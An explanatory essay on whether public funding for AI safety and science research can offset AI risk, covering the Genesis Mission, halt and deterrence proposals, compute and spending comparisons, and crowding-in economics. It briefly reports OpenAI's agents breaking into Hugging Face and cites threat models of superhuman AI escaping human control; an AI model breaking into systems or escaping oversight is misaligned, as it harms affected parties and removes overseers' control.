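Governments spend much more on AI for science in general than on AI safety. In November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research and development within ten years. The Department of Energy, which runs the American national laboratories, leads the mission. Darío Gil, the official in charge, said American research and development amounts to a trillion dollars a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

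The Department of Energy announced an initial $320m in December 2025, largely for projects at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5bn (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That month the department selected 278 projects involving 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 national laboratories. The largest is a three-year, $60m project to make nuclear facilities faster to build, safer and cheaper to run. In October the department announced more awards for what it calls "Super Intelligence" for science, bringing the first-year total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

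The Department of Energy's July announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), mentions no share reserved for protection against dangerous AI. It lists nuclear energy, mineral extraction, chip design and fusion as examples of the work. National security is also one of the programme's aims, so not all of the work counts as civilian research. Some projects may still produce protective tools.

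Parts of the programme could raise the threat. Better chip design can make computing power cheaper for everyone, including frontier companies. Participants get software for building AI agents, advanced models from industry partners, and time on powerful computers. The United States and Japan have also started a $1bn research partnership that includes biotechnology and laboratories run by AI and robots, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. Carrying out complex laboratory procedures is still a serious obstacle for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Automated laboratories could lower that obstacle if their operators did not check who was using them and for what.

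The effect on frontier models is probably much smaller, because companies build those models and have far larger budgets. Bengio and colleagues mention pledges of $500bn over four years for OpenAI's Stargate project alone. Most Genesis projects also seem to apply AI to a particular scientific problem.

But Genesis is also weak evidence for displacement. It gives scientists access to the companies' models, which adds users without taking anything from the teams that build the models. The programme may instead compete with other science for funding. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that critics find its goals hard to reconcile with cuts to federal science agencies. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

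### When defensive AI helps attackers

Reserving money for protective research would not remove the problem. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities, which can shift the balance between offence and defence in ways that are hard to predict. Their examples include tools that find software flaws and systems that help a government understand large amounts of data, which can also help it watch its citizens. They also cite a study that suggests attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

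Attackers can also start using a new tool sooner than defenders, because they lose very little if they try one that often fails. A power company has to know that an AI system is reliable before depending on it, and there is no standard way to check.

Bengio and colleagues do not conclude that governments should avoid defensive research. They say the balance depends partly on choices about research funding, access to models and standards for their use, and that broad restrictions could hold back defenders. A government could therefore give defenders a tool before it publishes the details, and pay for the reliability tests that hospitals and power companies need. There is little evidence yet on how well most such measures work against threats from AI, so a funder would have to judge each project without much confidence about how far it would protect people or add to the danger.

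### Whether companies would have made the advance anyway

Research adds to the danger only if it changes what happens. If companies would have made the same advance four weeks later, the research brought the danger forward by four weeks. In the earlier example, a capability advance raised the loss from 50 to 65. If these are yearly figures, having the capability four weeks early adds a one-time loss of 15 × 4/52, or about 1.2 units. If the same research also lowers the loss by one unit in every later year, it offsets that added loss in about 14 months.

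This calculation assumes that harm accumulates steadily. An early arrival is much worse if defenders needed those four weeks to finish a vaccine or repair a critical system, or if an attack during that time could cause irreversible damage.

Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate how much ChatGPT sped up the arrival of advanced AI. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200bn to $500bn in 2023, so an extra $10bn would be 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that the release brought forward artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at almost all intellectual tasks, by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly toward general intelligence, and that competition between large companies would make AI harder to regulate. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to reinforcement learning from human feedback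 (RLHF). Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are all rough personal judgements about a single product or one person's work, whereas a public programme may support hundreds of projects.

Another participant in the debate argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no harm but also no good. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. His answer applies to harm as well as benefit, so advocates of public research cannot dismiss its dangerous results as inevitable while taking full credit for its protective ones. Habryka recalled that people had defended their work on RLHF in earlier conversations by arguing that it might well not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always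 expected someone to develop the method sooner or later.

Public funding can speed up a protection more than a dangerous capability when companies have a strong reason to develop the capability but little reason to develop the protection. A company gains little from a system that detects new diseases in waste water, so public money might bring such a system forward by years while hardly affecting frontier AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a poor candidate for public funding by this standard, because every company that wanted to sell a chatbot would soon have needed something like it.

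Companies are less likely to make an advance on their own if it depends on resources that a government controls and they lack, such as national laboratories or restricted biological data. Public research that uses these resources could bring both protection and danger forward by years. The government also has more control over the spillover, because it can decide before the work begins who may use the data and equipment.

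## The case that public money is too small without limits on AI development

Some people accept that public research can speed up protection but doubt that governments could ever pay for enough of it. Companies spend far more on AI than governments do, and some dangers may have no defence, however much governments spend. These people therefore think governments have to limit which AI systems people build, who can access them, or how people use them. In the formula for net risk, such limits hold down the threat, T, while most protective research is meant to raise p, the share of harm prevented.

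### Halting AI development or deterring it

Barnett and Scher (2025) set out the strictest version of this case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and think that AI much more capable than people would probably escape human control and cause human extinction. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, partly by controlling the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Countries could then use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced systems until researchers had good reason to believe that work could safely resume, which could take decades.

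Barnett and Scher considered defensive acceleration as an alternative but thought it reckless to rely on. If advanced AI spreads to everyone, defences have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Threats of retaliation will not stop a suicidal terrorist, so each weapon needs a defence that blocks it, and they expect biological weapons to remain much easier to make than to defend against. They accept that defensive technology may avoid some of the risks. They also argue that if the main problems of AI safety take years or decades to solve, countries that race will solve only the easiest ones. A larger research budget cannot always make up for a lack of time.

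Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want limits but reject a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want abilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and without a way to verify compliance, each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret. They propose deterrence instead. A country that tried to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

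"Superintelligence Strategy" combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and with competitiveness, which includes building chip factories at home. The plan therefore includes government spending on AI, but it doesn't rely on that spending alone to offset the danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. Power and water companies may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because they cannot interrupt service or the software's maker has closed. A web browser that updates itself often is much safer. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which failed to produce an impermeable defence despite heavy spending. They would share a dual-use technology widely if it favoured defenders, and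 restrict it if it favoured attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

They add that most of the difficulty is not technical. A grant can pay engineers to make chips report their location, but governments still have to catch smugglers and persuade other countries to do the same.

In the earlier example, a capability advance raised T from 100 to 130, and protection (p) had to rise from 0.50 to about 0.615 to keep the loss at 50. If no defence exists against 40 per cent of the threat, p cannot exceed 0.6, whatever the budget, and the loss cannot fall below 52. Limits on AI development would then have to reduce T to 125 to return the loss to 50.

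Nobody has measured how much of the threat cannot be defended against. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of misuse and of losing control as high under light regulation and low under a halt, but these ratings are their own judgements. They say a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. They also say a world that relies on threats of sabotage would have unclear stability and a high risk of war.

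### What companies and governments spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720bn to $740bn on capital investment in 2026, according to forecasts that Fitzgerald collected in October (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They spent over $210bn in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

American public spending is harder to count. NITRD (2026), the programme that coordinates federal computing research, estimates that agencies spent $2.36bn on research mainly about AI in the 2025 fiscal year. About $1.5bn remains after subtracting spending by the Department of War, its research agency DARPA, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Neither figure includes AI work that agencies count under other headings, such as robotics and data analysis. An older series, which NITRD describes as non-defence,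 put that work at $1.2bn in 2023. These figures predate the Genesis Mission.

UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6bn to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. In 2021, the European Commission set a target of spending €1bn a year on AI from its research and digital programmes. Chinese spending is the least certain. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated in 2019 that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018.

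| Who spends it | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720bn–$740bn in 2026 | All capital investment, including some unrelated to AI; no salaries |
| American civilian agencies | About $1.5bn in fiscal 2025 | Research mainly about AI |
| UKRI | £1.6bn over 2026–30, or about £400m a year | Money aimed directly at AI, but not AI work in UKRI's other programmes |
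| European Commission | Target of €1bn a year | Research and deployment; no spending by member states |
| Chinese government | A few billion dollars in 2018 | Civilian and military research; an outside estimate |
| Funders of research on AI misuse and misalignment | About $100m a year around 2025 | The Institute for Progress's rough estimate |

The ratio of the first row to the second, almost 500 to one, is a misleading measure of how much more companies spend than the American government. Capital investment pays for buildings and machines that last for years, and many of the machines serve customers rather than train new models. About a third of Amazon's investment in the third quarter went to businesses other than cloud computing. The total also leaves out developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power.

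The size of the public research budget also doesn't show how much protection it provides. The American government says it funds AI research to complement industry and help the country dominate the field, and its priorities include better reasoning and planning. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the federal body that tests advanced models, requested only $48m for AI research in 2026. In China, the research group Concordia AI counted 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. But EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that there are no clear figures for their funding.

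Growth rates are easier to compare. While the companies' investment was rising rapidly, the White House proposed cutting funding for research mainly about AI, including military research, by about a fifth in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress gave the main research agencies more than the president requested, so the actual cut was probably smaller. But public spending would have to grow very quickly just to keep its present share.

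### Who has the computers and the researchers

Governments once owned many of the best computers for AI. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 per cent.

The researchers searched company announcements, existing lists and other public records for systems with AI chips. They included a system if it had at least 1 per cent of the computing power of the leading machine when it started running. They added up the theoretical performance of 470 systems by type of owner. They believe they found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Google reveals little about the chips it makes for itself, so the companies' true share could be higher. It could also be lower if governments run secret systems. A system's owner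 is also not always its user, since a university can rent a company's machines.

The leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year, compared with 1.9 times for public-sector systems. At those rates, the gap doubles about every two years. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth about $7bn. An equivalent machine would have cost the American government more than four years of its civilian budget for research mainly about AI.

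Companies also produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. "Notable" includes models that set a record or attracted many citations, so the figure does not measure danger. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) concludes that universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging and checking research instead.

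Public money still has a large role in published research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined almost 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent of the papers, and large technology companies funded 10 per cent. These figures come from the papers' acknowledgements, where a company may not mention that it paid its own staff. The data also end before most of the recent investment.

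Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading research institutions moved to industry. Pay is one obvious reason. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised research jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, while leading American developers commonly offered several hundred thousand dollars plus shares. At the extreme, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100m.

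### How many researchers £100m could hire

Suppose a government spends £100m over four years, or £25m a year, entirely on researchers. Suppose also that 5,000 people worldwide do research on the most advanced models. This number is an assumption, because there is no agreed count.

| Yearly cost of each researcher | Number hired for four years | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £250,000 (high public pay, with pensions and overheads) | 100 | 2% |
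| £750,000 (assumed market pay, including shares) | 33 | 0.7% |
| £2m (pay for some senior researchers) | 12 | 0.2% |

If half the budget went to equipment, the government could hire only half as many researchers. If there were only 2,000 such researchers, the 33 hired at market pay would make up 1.7 per cent of them. Even a £1bn programme would hire only about 7 per cent of the assumed 5,000 at that pay.

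Companies could also replace the people who left, many of whom would probably come from safety teams. A programme of this size therefore has little chance of slowing dangerous work by hiring away the people who do it. A government that owns a small and shrinking share of the machines also cannot draw much computing capacity away from companies.

This is good evidence that public funding can't displace dangerous AI development, but much weaker evidence that it can't protect people from it. A fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, however much Google spends on data centres.

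### What a small budget can still do

Thirty-three people would make a large difference in some fields. Barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification, for example. A £100m programme at market pay could increase their number by two-thirds, and one at public pay could triple it if enough qualified people accepted the jobs.

Small organisations can also investigate large ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company asked outside groups to examine what had happened. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36m grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The grant is tiny compared with the cost of a data centre, but it helped maintain a team skilled enough to do the work.

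Private donors may soon have much more to give. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. His estimate covers all causes, and he gave no figure for AI safety. Much of the money depends on the value of the companies that safety researchers study. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if those companies lost 80 per cent of their value. One person he consulted replied that the money might matter less then, because AI would be advancing more slowly. Public funding would give researchers an income that depends less on the industry's success.

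A smaller country may find it easier to provide research than to impose limits. Britain cannot halt AI development in California or Beijing, but it can test models and develop ways to check compliance with an agreement. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10m for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It suggests that these countries could act as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers of agreements.

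### Why limits and research may need each other

In the simple formula, limits and protection can partly substitute for each other. If research raises p from 0.50 to 0.58, a government can let T rise to 119 and still have an offset. Better protection also makes each unit of threat that limits prevent matter less, because less of the harm would have got through.

Research funding and limits on AI development work better together when protection takes time to build. Suppose research adds 0.04 to p each year, starting from 0.50, and T rises from 100 to 130. If the whole rise happens in the first year, the loss is about 60 at the end of that year and about 55 a year later. If limits spread the rise evenly over three years, the loss stays below 51 throughout. The yearly research budget is the same in both cases, and both losses are just under 50 after three years. The slower rise avoids most of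 the extra harm in the meantime. These numbers are illustrative, and real research may progress much less steadily.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses an economic model of a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to existing dangers. In the model's main case, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance without this shift is 25 per cent, the shift reduces it to 14 per cent.

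The best rule tested that also slowed capability research did at most one percentage point better. This result counts against the claim that only slower development can help, though a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe is far too high to count as an offset. The result also does not favour grants over regulation, because the extra computing power comes from the developer's own machines under a regulator's rules.

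The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers. Such a rule could give safety research far more than a typical grant. Google spent roughly $30bn on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter of 2026, so 1 per cent of those purchases would be worth about $300m, three times the estimated $100m that goes to research on misuse and misalignment in a year. But the machines would be of little use without researchers to run the experiments, and a government could pay those researchers.

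Developers may resist such rules. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders said the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Public testers also depend on what developers give them. Barnett and Scher warn that a company could give outside testers a weaker version of its model, or put little effort into finding the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI chose to invite Redwood Research, but another company might refuse. A legal right of access would make publicly funded testing more reliable, and the results would help governments decide which models to restrict.

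Better research could also make the limits less severe. Barnett and Scher argue that no agreement could currently ban misaligned AI while allowing most other progress, because researchers cannot reliably tell which systems are misaligned. If they learned to, countries could stop only those systems and let other work continue.

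## Whether public research money adds to private research or replaces it

A small public budget could still have a large effect if it changed how much companies spend on their own research. Economists have studied this for decades, mainly in defence, medicine and manufacturing. Most recent work finds that public research money leads firms to spend more, an effect called crowding in. This is good for economic growth but a problem for a government that hopes to draw effort away from dangerous AI, which requires companies to do less of some kinds of work.

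### How public money can raise or lower private spending

Research often has large fixed costs that several projects can share. Suppose a company could earn £10m from a new sensor but would have to spend £12m to develop it, including £4m on a laboratory, so it would drop the idea. If a government contract for a different sensor pays for the laboratory, the company can develop its own sensor for £8m and make a profit. The public money has led it to spend £8m that it would otherwise have kept. The same thing can happen when engineers learn a technique on a public project and use it on a private one.

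Public money also helps firms that cannot borrow. John Van Reenen, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy* (2022) why lenders are a poor source of money for research. An inventor has to reveal an idea to convince an investor of its value, and the investor may then steal it. Firms therefore tend to pay for research out of their own funds, and a grant lets them start projects they could not otherwise afford. Firms that received no grant can also benefit through spillovers, when they hire people who worked on the project or build on its results.

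Public research money can replace private research when scientists are scarce. Training a physicist takes years, so a government that suddenly wants more physicists has to hire some of them away from companies. Public money can also replace private money when a firm wins a grant for a project it would have paid for anyway. The firm's rivals may then cut their own research if they expect to copy the results.

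*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that inventions from universities and public institutes replaced some corporate inventions and reduced companies' demand for their own research. One possible reason is that start-ups brought the university inventions to market, where they competed with the companies' own. Advances in abstract knowledge had little or no effect on companies, but people trained at universities made them more innovative. A later version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, also found that university science affected companies mainly through PhD graduates and university patents. A public AI programme may therefore help companies more by training people than by publishing papers.

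Some of these effects may last longer than others. *Public R&D, private R&D and growth* (Huang, Lai and Peretto, 2025) models an economy in which public research takes workers from companies but also gives companies useful knowledge and contact with public researchers. In the short run, research at each firm can rise or fall. In the long run, firms enter or leave the market until the loss of workers no longer affects research at the typical firm, and only the benefits remain. Total private research, however, rises with public research while the public share of the workforce is small, and falls once that share is large. If AI works in the same way, a small public programme would add to companies' total research, and only a very large one would reduce it.

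### What defence budgets reveal

Measuring how much private research public money prompts is hard because governments do not hand out the money at random. If they tend to help struggling industries, private research will often fall just as public money arrives, and the money will seem to have replaced it. If they prefer thriving industries, private research will rise for other reasons, and the money will seem to have caused the increase.

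Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, dealt with this problem by using changes in military budgets. Countries usually change their spending on defence research because of wars, terrorist attacks or elections, and seldom because of a particular industry's prospects. American defence research grew under Ronald Reagan, shrank after the Cold War and grew again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Japan expanded its military activities after North Korea tested missiles in the late 1990s. These changes affect some industries much more than others.

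Suppose a country adds £100m to its defence research budget after an attack. If aerospace normally gets 40 per cent of such money and textiles 1 per cent, the researchers would predict £40m more for aerospace and £1m more for textiles. They can then check whether private research in aerospace grew unusually fast in the following year. They use the predicted amounts to isolate the part of public spending that came from the military budget, because the actual amounts might reflect an industry's lobbying or its prospects. To calculate each industry's share, they combine American and French figures from the previous year, giving more weight to whichever country had patents more like those of the country under study.

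They applied this method to 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009, controlling for lasting differences between industries in each country, events that affected an industry everywhere in a given year, and each country's long-run trend. Their preferred elasticity was 0.518, so a 10 per cent rise in public research money raised private research in the same industry by about 5 per cent a year later. The estimates were smaller without the defence method, perhaps because governments tend to help industries that are doing badly, though errors in the data could have the same effect.

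The main threat to this result is that war also raises expected demand. After an attack, an aircraft maker might do more research because it expects to sell more aircraft, even without a research contract. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked at military spending on purchases and wages, excluding research. This spending also signals future demand, but it was unrelated to either public or private research. The estimate also stayed close to 0.5 when the researchers left out the United States or France.

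The result is still imprecise, with a standard error of 0.204 and a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Much of the variation in predicted defence spending also comes from national budget changes in a particular year, so the researchers could not control for everything else that changed in the country that year. They did control for national income and, in separate tests, for tax credits, business taxes and the government's political orientation.

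The researchers also followed about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015, comparing each firm before and after it received public money. The elasticity was 0.119, equivalent to €0.85 of extra private research for each public euro. This estimate is consistent with no effect by the usual 95 per cent standard. It may be smaller than the industry estimate because it leaves out research by other firms that benefited from spillovers.

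In 2002, for example, the American aerospace industry received $4,306m of public research money, of which $3,026m was for defence, and spent $5,349m of its own on research. Defence accounted for about 70 per cent of the public money. Multiplying that share by the elasticity of 0.518 implies that removing the defence money would reduce private research by about 36 per cent. Moretti and colleagues therefore credit defence research with $1,948m of extra private research, or about 64 cents per dollar. This calculation applies an elasticity estimated from smaller changes to a larger one. If the elasticity stayed at 0.518 throughout the cut, the loss would be about $2,500m.

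Private research also rose in the same industry abroad. For example, more American public money for chemical research seemed to raise private chemical research in Germany. The elasticities ranged from 0.15 to 0.91, depending on how the researchers measured the closeness of two countries, and one of the five measures showed no clear effect. Extra private research in one country, by contrast, either had no effect on companies elsewhere or led them to do less. Moretti and colleagues suggest this difference may arise because governments fund more basic research or require researchers to publish their findings. If the same is true of AI, a public programme in one country could also increase private research in a rival country.

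Moretti and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the same main conclusion. But their headline elasticity covers only research that governments pay companies to do. When they added research at universities and government laboratories to their analysis, it had no significant effect on companies' spending. Much of Britain's new AI money will go to public bodies, such as the AI Security Institute, rather than to companies, so the headline elasticity does not apply to it. The closest result in the study is the one for universities and government laboratories, which suggests that this money may not change private spending much in either direction.

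### When the money goes into higher pay

Some of an increase in research spending can go to higher pay for scientists rather than more research, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists grows slowly. Austan Goolsbee, then an economist at the University of Chicago, found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that American public research money significantly raised scientists' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. He therefore concluded that conventional estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

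Suppose a country spends £1bn on research, all of it on salaries, and a public programme raises this to £1.1bn. If pay rises by 3 per cent as a result, the country can afford only about 6.8 per cent more researchers. Spending has risen by 10 per cent, so using it to measure the growth in research would overstate the increase by almost half.

Goolsbee also argued that higher pay reduces research at companies that get no public money, because they have to pay more for the same scientists. A study that compares subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones can easily miss this. Van Reenen points out that pay goes up for both groups, and the statistical controls for each year remove any change that affects all firms.

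More encouragingly, Moretti and colleagues found that where public research money rose, the number of research workers in the industry rose much more than their pay did. This part of the evidence is weaker because it rests mostly on simple correlations, and the defence method gave results too imprecise to confirm it across countries. The new workers may also have come from other industries or from abroad. If so, research may have fallen in the industries they left, and a study of each industry's own public money might not show that loss.

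The supply of researchers does grow over longer periods. Van Reenen reports that the United States had 5.3 researchers per thousand workers in 1981 and 9.2 in 2017. He prefers policies that train more researchers, because they increase the amount of research and reduce its cost. The drawback for AI is that such policies would make capability research cheaper too, unless the training was specific to protection.

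In the short run, the leading developers can outbid a public AI programme for specialists, so the programme would probably draw staff from universities and charities first. It might then weaken independent safety research while hardly affecting the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

### Medicine, small firms and large firms

Medical research offers a test that does not depend on companies' spending. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) studied grants from the National Institutes of Health, the American government's main funder of medical research. The agency's rigid peer-review rules give some research areas more money than others for reasons that have little to do with their commercial prospects. The researchers used this variation to estimate the effect of extra funding, and linked grants to the private inventions that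 drew on them. An extra $10m of public money led to a net increase of 2.3 private patents.

This result counts against the idea that public science simply replaces private invention, although patents vary widely in value. *The impact of R&D policies* (2026), Finnish economist Paolo Fornaro's review of about twenty years of research, reports that the later journal version also found effects in research areas the grants had not targeted. It describes a similar pattern for American energy grants to small companies. Later patents that built on the funded work were sometimes on quite different subjects, and some came from outside the United States. Funders of protective AI research would have to expect some of its results to end up in fields they had not chosen.

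The Czech programme ALFA provides unusually clear evidence about which firms respond to public funding. It gave about €340m to research projects between 2011 and 2018. Independent reviewers scored each application, and projects above a threshold received money. *Crowding in or crowding out?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2025) compares firms whose projects scored just above the threshold with firms whose projects scored just below it. A difference of a point or two is partly luck, so the two groups should have been similar apart from the grant.

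At small and medium-sized firms, each crown of subsidy was associated with about 2.3 crowns of additional research spending. The effect continued after the projects ended, possibly because the same agency gave the firms further grants. At large firms, the subsidies crowded out private research money. An earlier report on the same programme, *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (2023), defines large firms as those with at least 250 employees. These firms used more public money and less of their own during their projects, but this change had largely disappeared once the projects ended.

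Bajgar and Srholec give several reasons why size might matter. Small firms find it harder to borrow, and winning a competitive grant may persuade investors that they are worth backing. Large firms have many projects under way, so they can easily submit one for a grant that they would have carried out anyway. In the 2025 analysis, access to finance explained an important part of the difference.

The extra spending did not produce a measurable increase in patents, jobs or productivity. This does not show that the research was useless, because most grants were small compared with the firms' total business. Bajgar and Srholec calculate that the extra research would have needed annual returns of hundreds of per cent to show up in the firms' overall results. They also could not detect benefits to other firms.

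Spanish data suggest that the size of the grant also matters. In *When More Is Not Better*, Sancho-Bosch and Huergo (2025) studied manufacturers from 2008 to 2018. As public money covered a larger share of a firm's research costs, the firm's net research spending first rose and then fell. Spending peaked at a smaller share for larger firms. Sancho-Bosch and Huergo therefore recommend that governments gradually lower the maximum subsidy rate as firms get bigger.

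The leading AI developers are much more like ALFA's large firms than its small ones. They can raise billions from investors and have many projects to choose from, so a grant for safety research might pay for work they already planned to do. Small cyber security companies are better candidates for grants. If British firms responded to the Cyber Shield's £25m challenge fund as small Czech firms did to ALFA, they would do about £57m of additional research. That is a useful amount for a new defensive tool, but it would not noticeably change the direction of AI development.

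### How strong the general evidence is

Fornaro concludes that most studies find that public money increases private research (crowding in), whether it comes as grants or tax credits. The effects on patents and productivity are less certain and may take many years to appear. An earlier survey he describes found that about 60 per cent of studies supported crowding in. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* reports that about 40 to 45 per cent of estimates in existing reviews show either no additional private research or crowding out.

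Published studies may also overstate the benefit, because clear positive results are easier to publish. One analysis in the Finnish review combined 52 studies and corrected for this bias. It still found that public money does not reduce private research, but the remaining increase was weak. Another review found that older studies reported crowding out more often than newer ones, perhaps because newer studies usually have better data.

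Firms can also make their research spending look larger than it is. Fornaro describes a study of Chinese tax incentives in which part of the apparent increase came from companies relabelling ordinary costs as research. Moretti and colleagues think relabelling cannot explain all of their own result, because productivity also rose, which relabelling would not cause. If a government rewards spending on safety, AI companies could similarly count existing work on reliability or product testing as safety spending.

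The effect also depends on the type of public research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined major changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War. Non-defence research increased innovation and, in the long run, business productivity, with an estimated return of 140 to 210 per cent. According to Fornaro, they found no similar effect for defence research. He attributes the difference mainly to publicly funded basic research, which tends to produce more spillovers. Results from defence contracts may therefore not apply to civilian AI, even though the defence studies use a better method for isolating cause.

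### Why the elasticity cannot be carried over to AI

An elasticity compares percentages, so it does not say how much private money follows each public pound. If private research is R and public research is S, the elasticity is

(ΔR/R) ÷ (ΔS/S)

where Δ means the change in each amount. Rearranging this gives the extra private money for each extra unit of public money:

ΔR/ΔS = elasticity × R/S

How much private research each public dollar adds depends on how large private research is compared with public research. The American think tank ITIF (2021) appears to have read the elasticity of 0.52 as meaning that each dollar of defence research adds 52 cents of private research. That would be correct only if companies and the government spent the same amount on research.

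| Setting | Private money for each unit of public money | Elasticity | Implied extra private research |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aerospace, 2002 | 1.2 | 0.518 | $0.64 per dollar |
| French firms, average | About 7 | 0.119 | €0.85 per euro |
| OECD industries, average | About 12 | 0.518 | $6 per dollar |
| AI, if companies spent 100 times as much | 100 | 0.518 | $52 per dollar |
| Four companies' capital investment against American civilian AI research | Almost 500 | 0.518 | About $250 per dollar |

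The last row gives implausible results for AI. It implies that if American agencies raised their $1.5bn of civilian AI research by a tenth, or $150m, four companies would invest an extra $38bn in response. If the elasticity of 0.518 were constant, doubling a programme of only $1m would raise the whole industry's spending by 43 per cent.

None of the mechanisms behind crowding in could produce effects this large. A public laboratory that costs $150m cannot remove enough of a company's fixed costs to make $38bn of new projects profitable. The largest developers are not short of credit the way a small Czech manufacturer is. Spillovers are more plausible, because one good idea can be useful to every company, but their value depends on the idea, not on the ratio between the public and private budgets.

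Moretti and colleagues estimated their elasticity from industries where companies' own research spending averaged about 12 times the research funding they received from the government. A ratio of 100 is far above that average. Their data end in 2009, before the recent boom in AI, and cover broad industries such as chemicals. Capital investment is also a poor measure of AI research.

The choice of which research to count can change the answer as much as the choice of elasticity. Suppose a government spends £100m on defensive AI research and companies spend £200m on the same kind of work. The ratio of private to public spending is then two, and an elasticity of 0.518 implies about £1.04 of extra private research per public pound. If the evaluator counts all AI research instead, the ratio may be in the hundreds, even though the government has done the same thing. The defence studies don't show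 which research should be counted.

Estimates in pounds or euros from similar recipients are a better guide. They suggest effects ranging from a loss of private research at large firms to a gain of one or two pounds at small ones. Even direct contributions from companies need careful treatment. The credits and support that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the AI Biosecurity Lab may cost them less than the stated value. An evaluator would also have to know whether the companies would have offered biosecurity researchers similar help without the lab.

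### Growth and danger can rise together

Economists usually worry about crowding out because they assume that companies do too little research. *Heart of Darkness* (2000), by Paul David and Bronwyn Hall, questions whether crowding out is always bad. When companies race to be first, each may gain a great deal from finishing slightly earlier while the public gains very little. Several companies may also pursue almost the same project. In these cases, companies can do more research than the public would want, and losing some of it would do no harm. Van Reenen describes the same problem as an "arms race" in research, though he reports that the benefits of knowledge spillovers outweigh it for the American economy as a whole.

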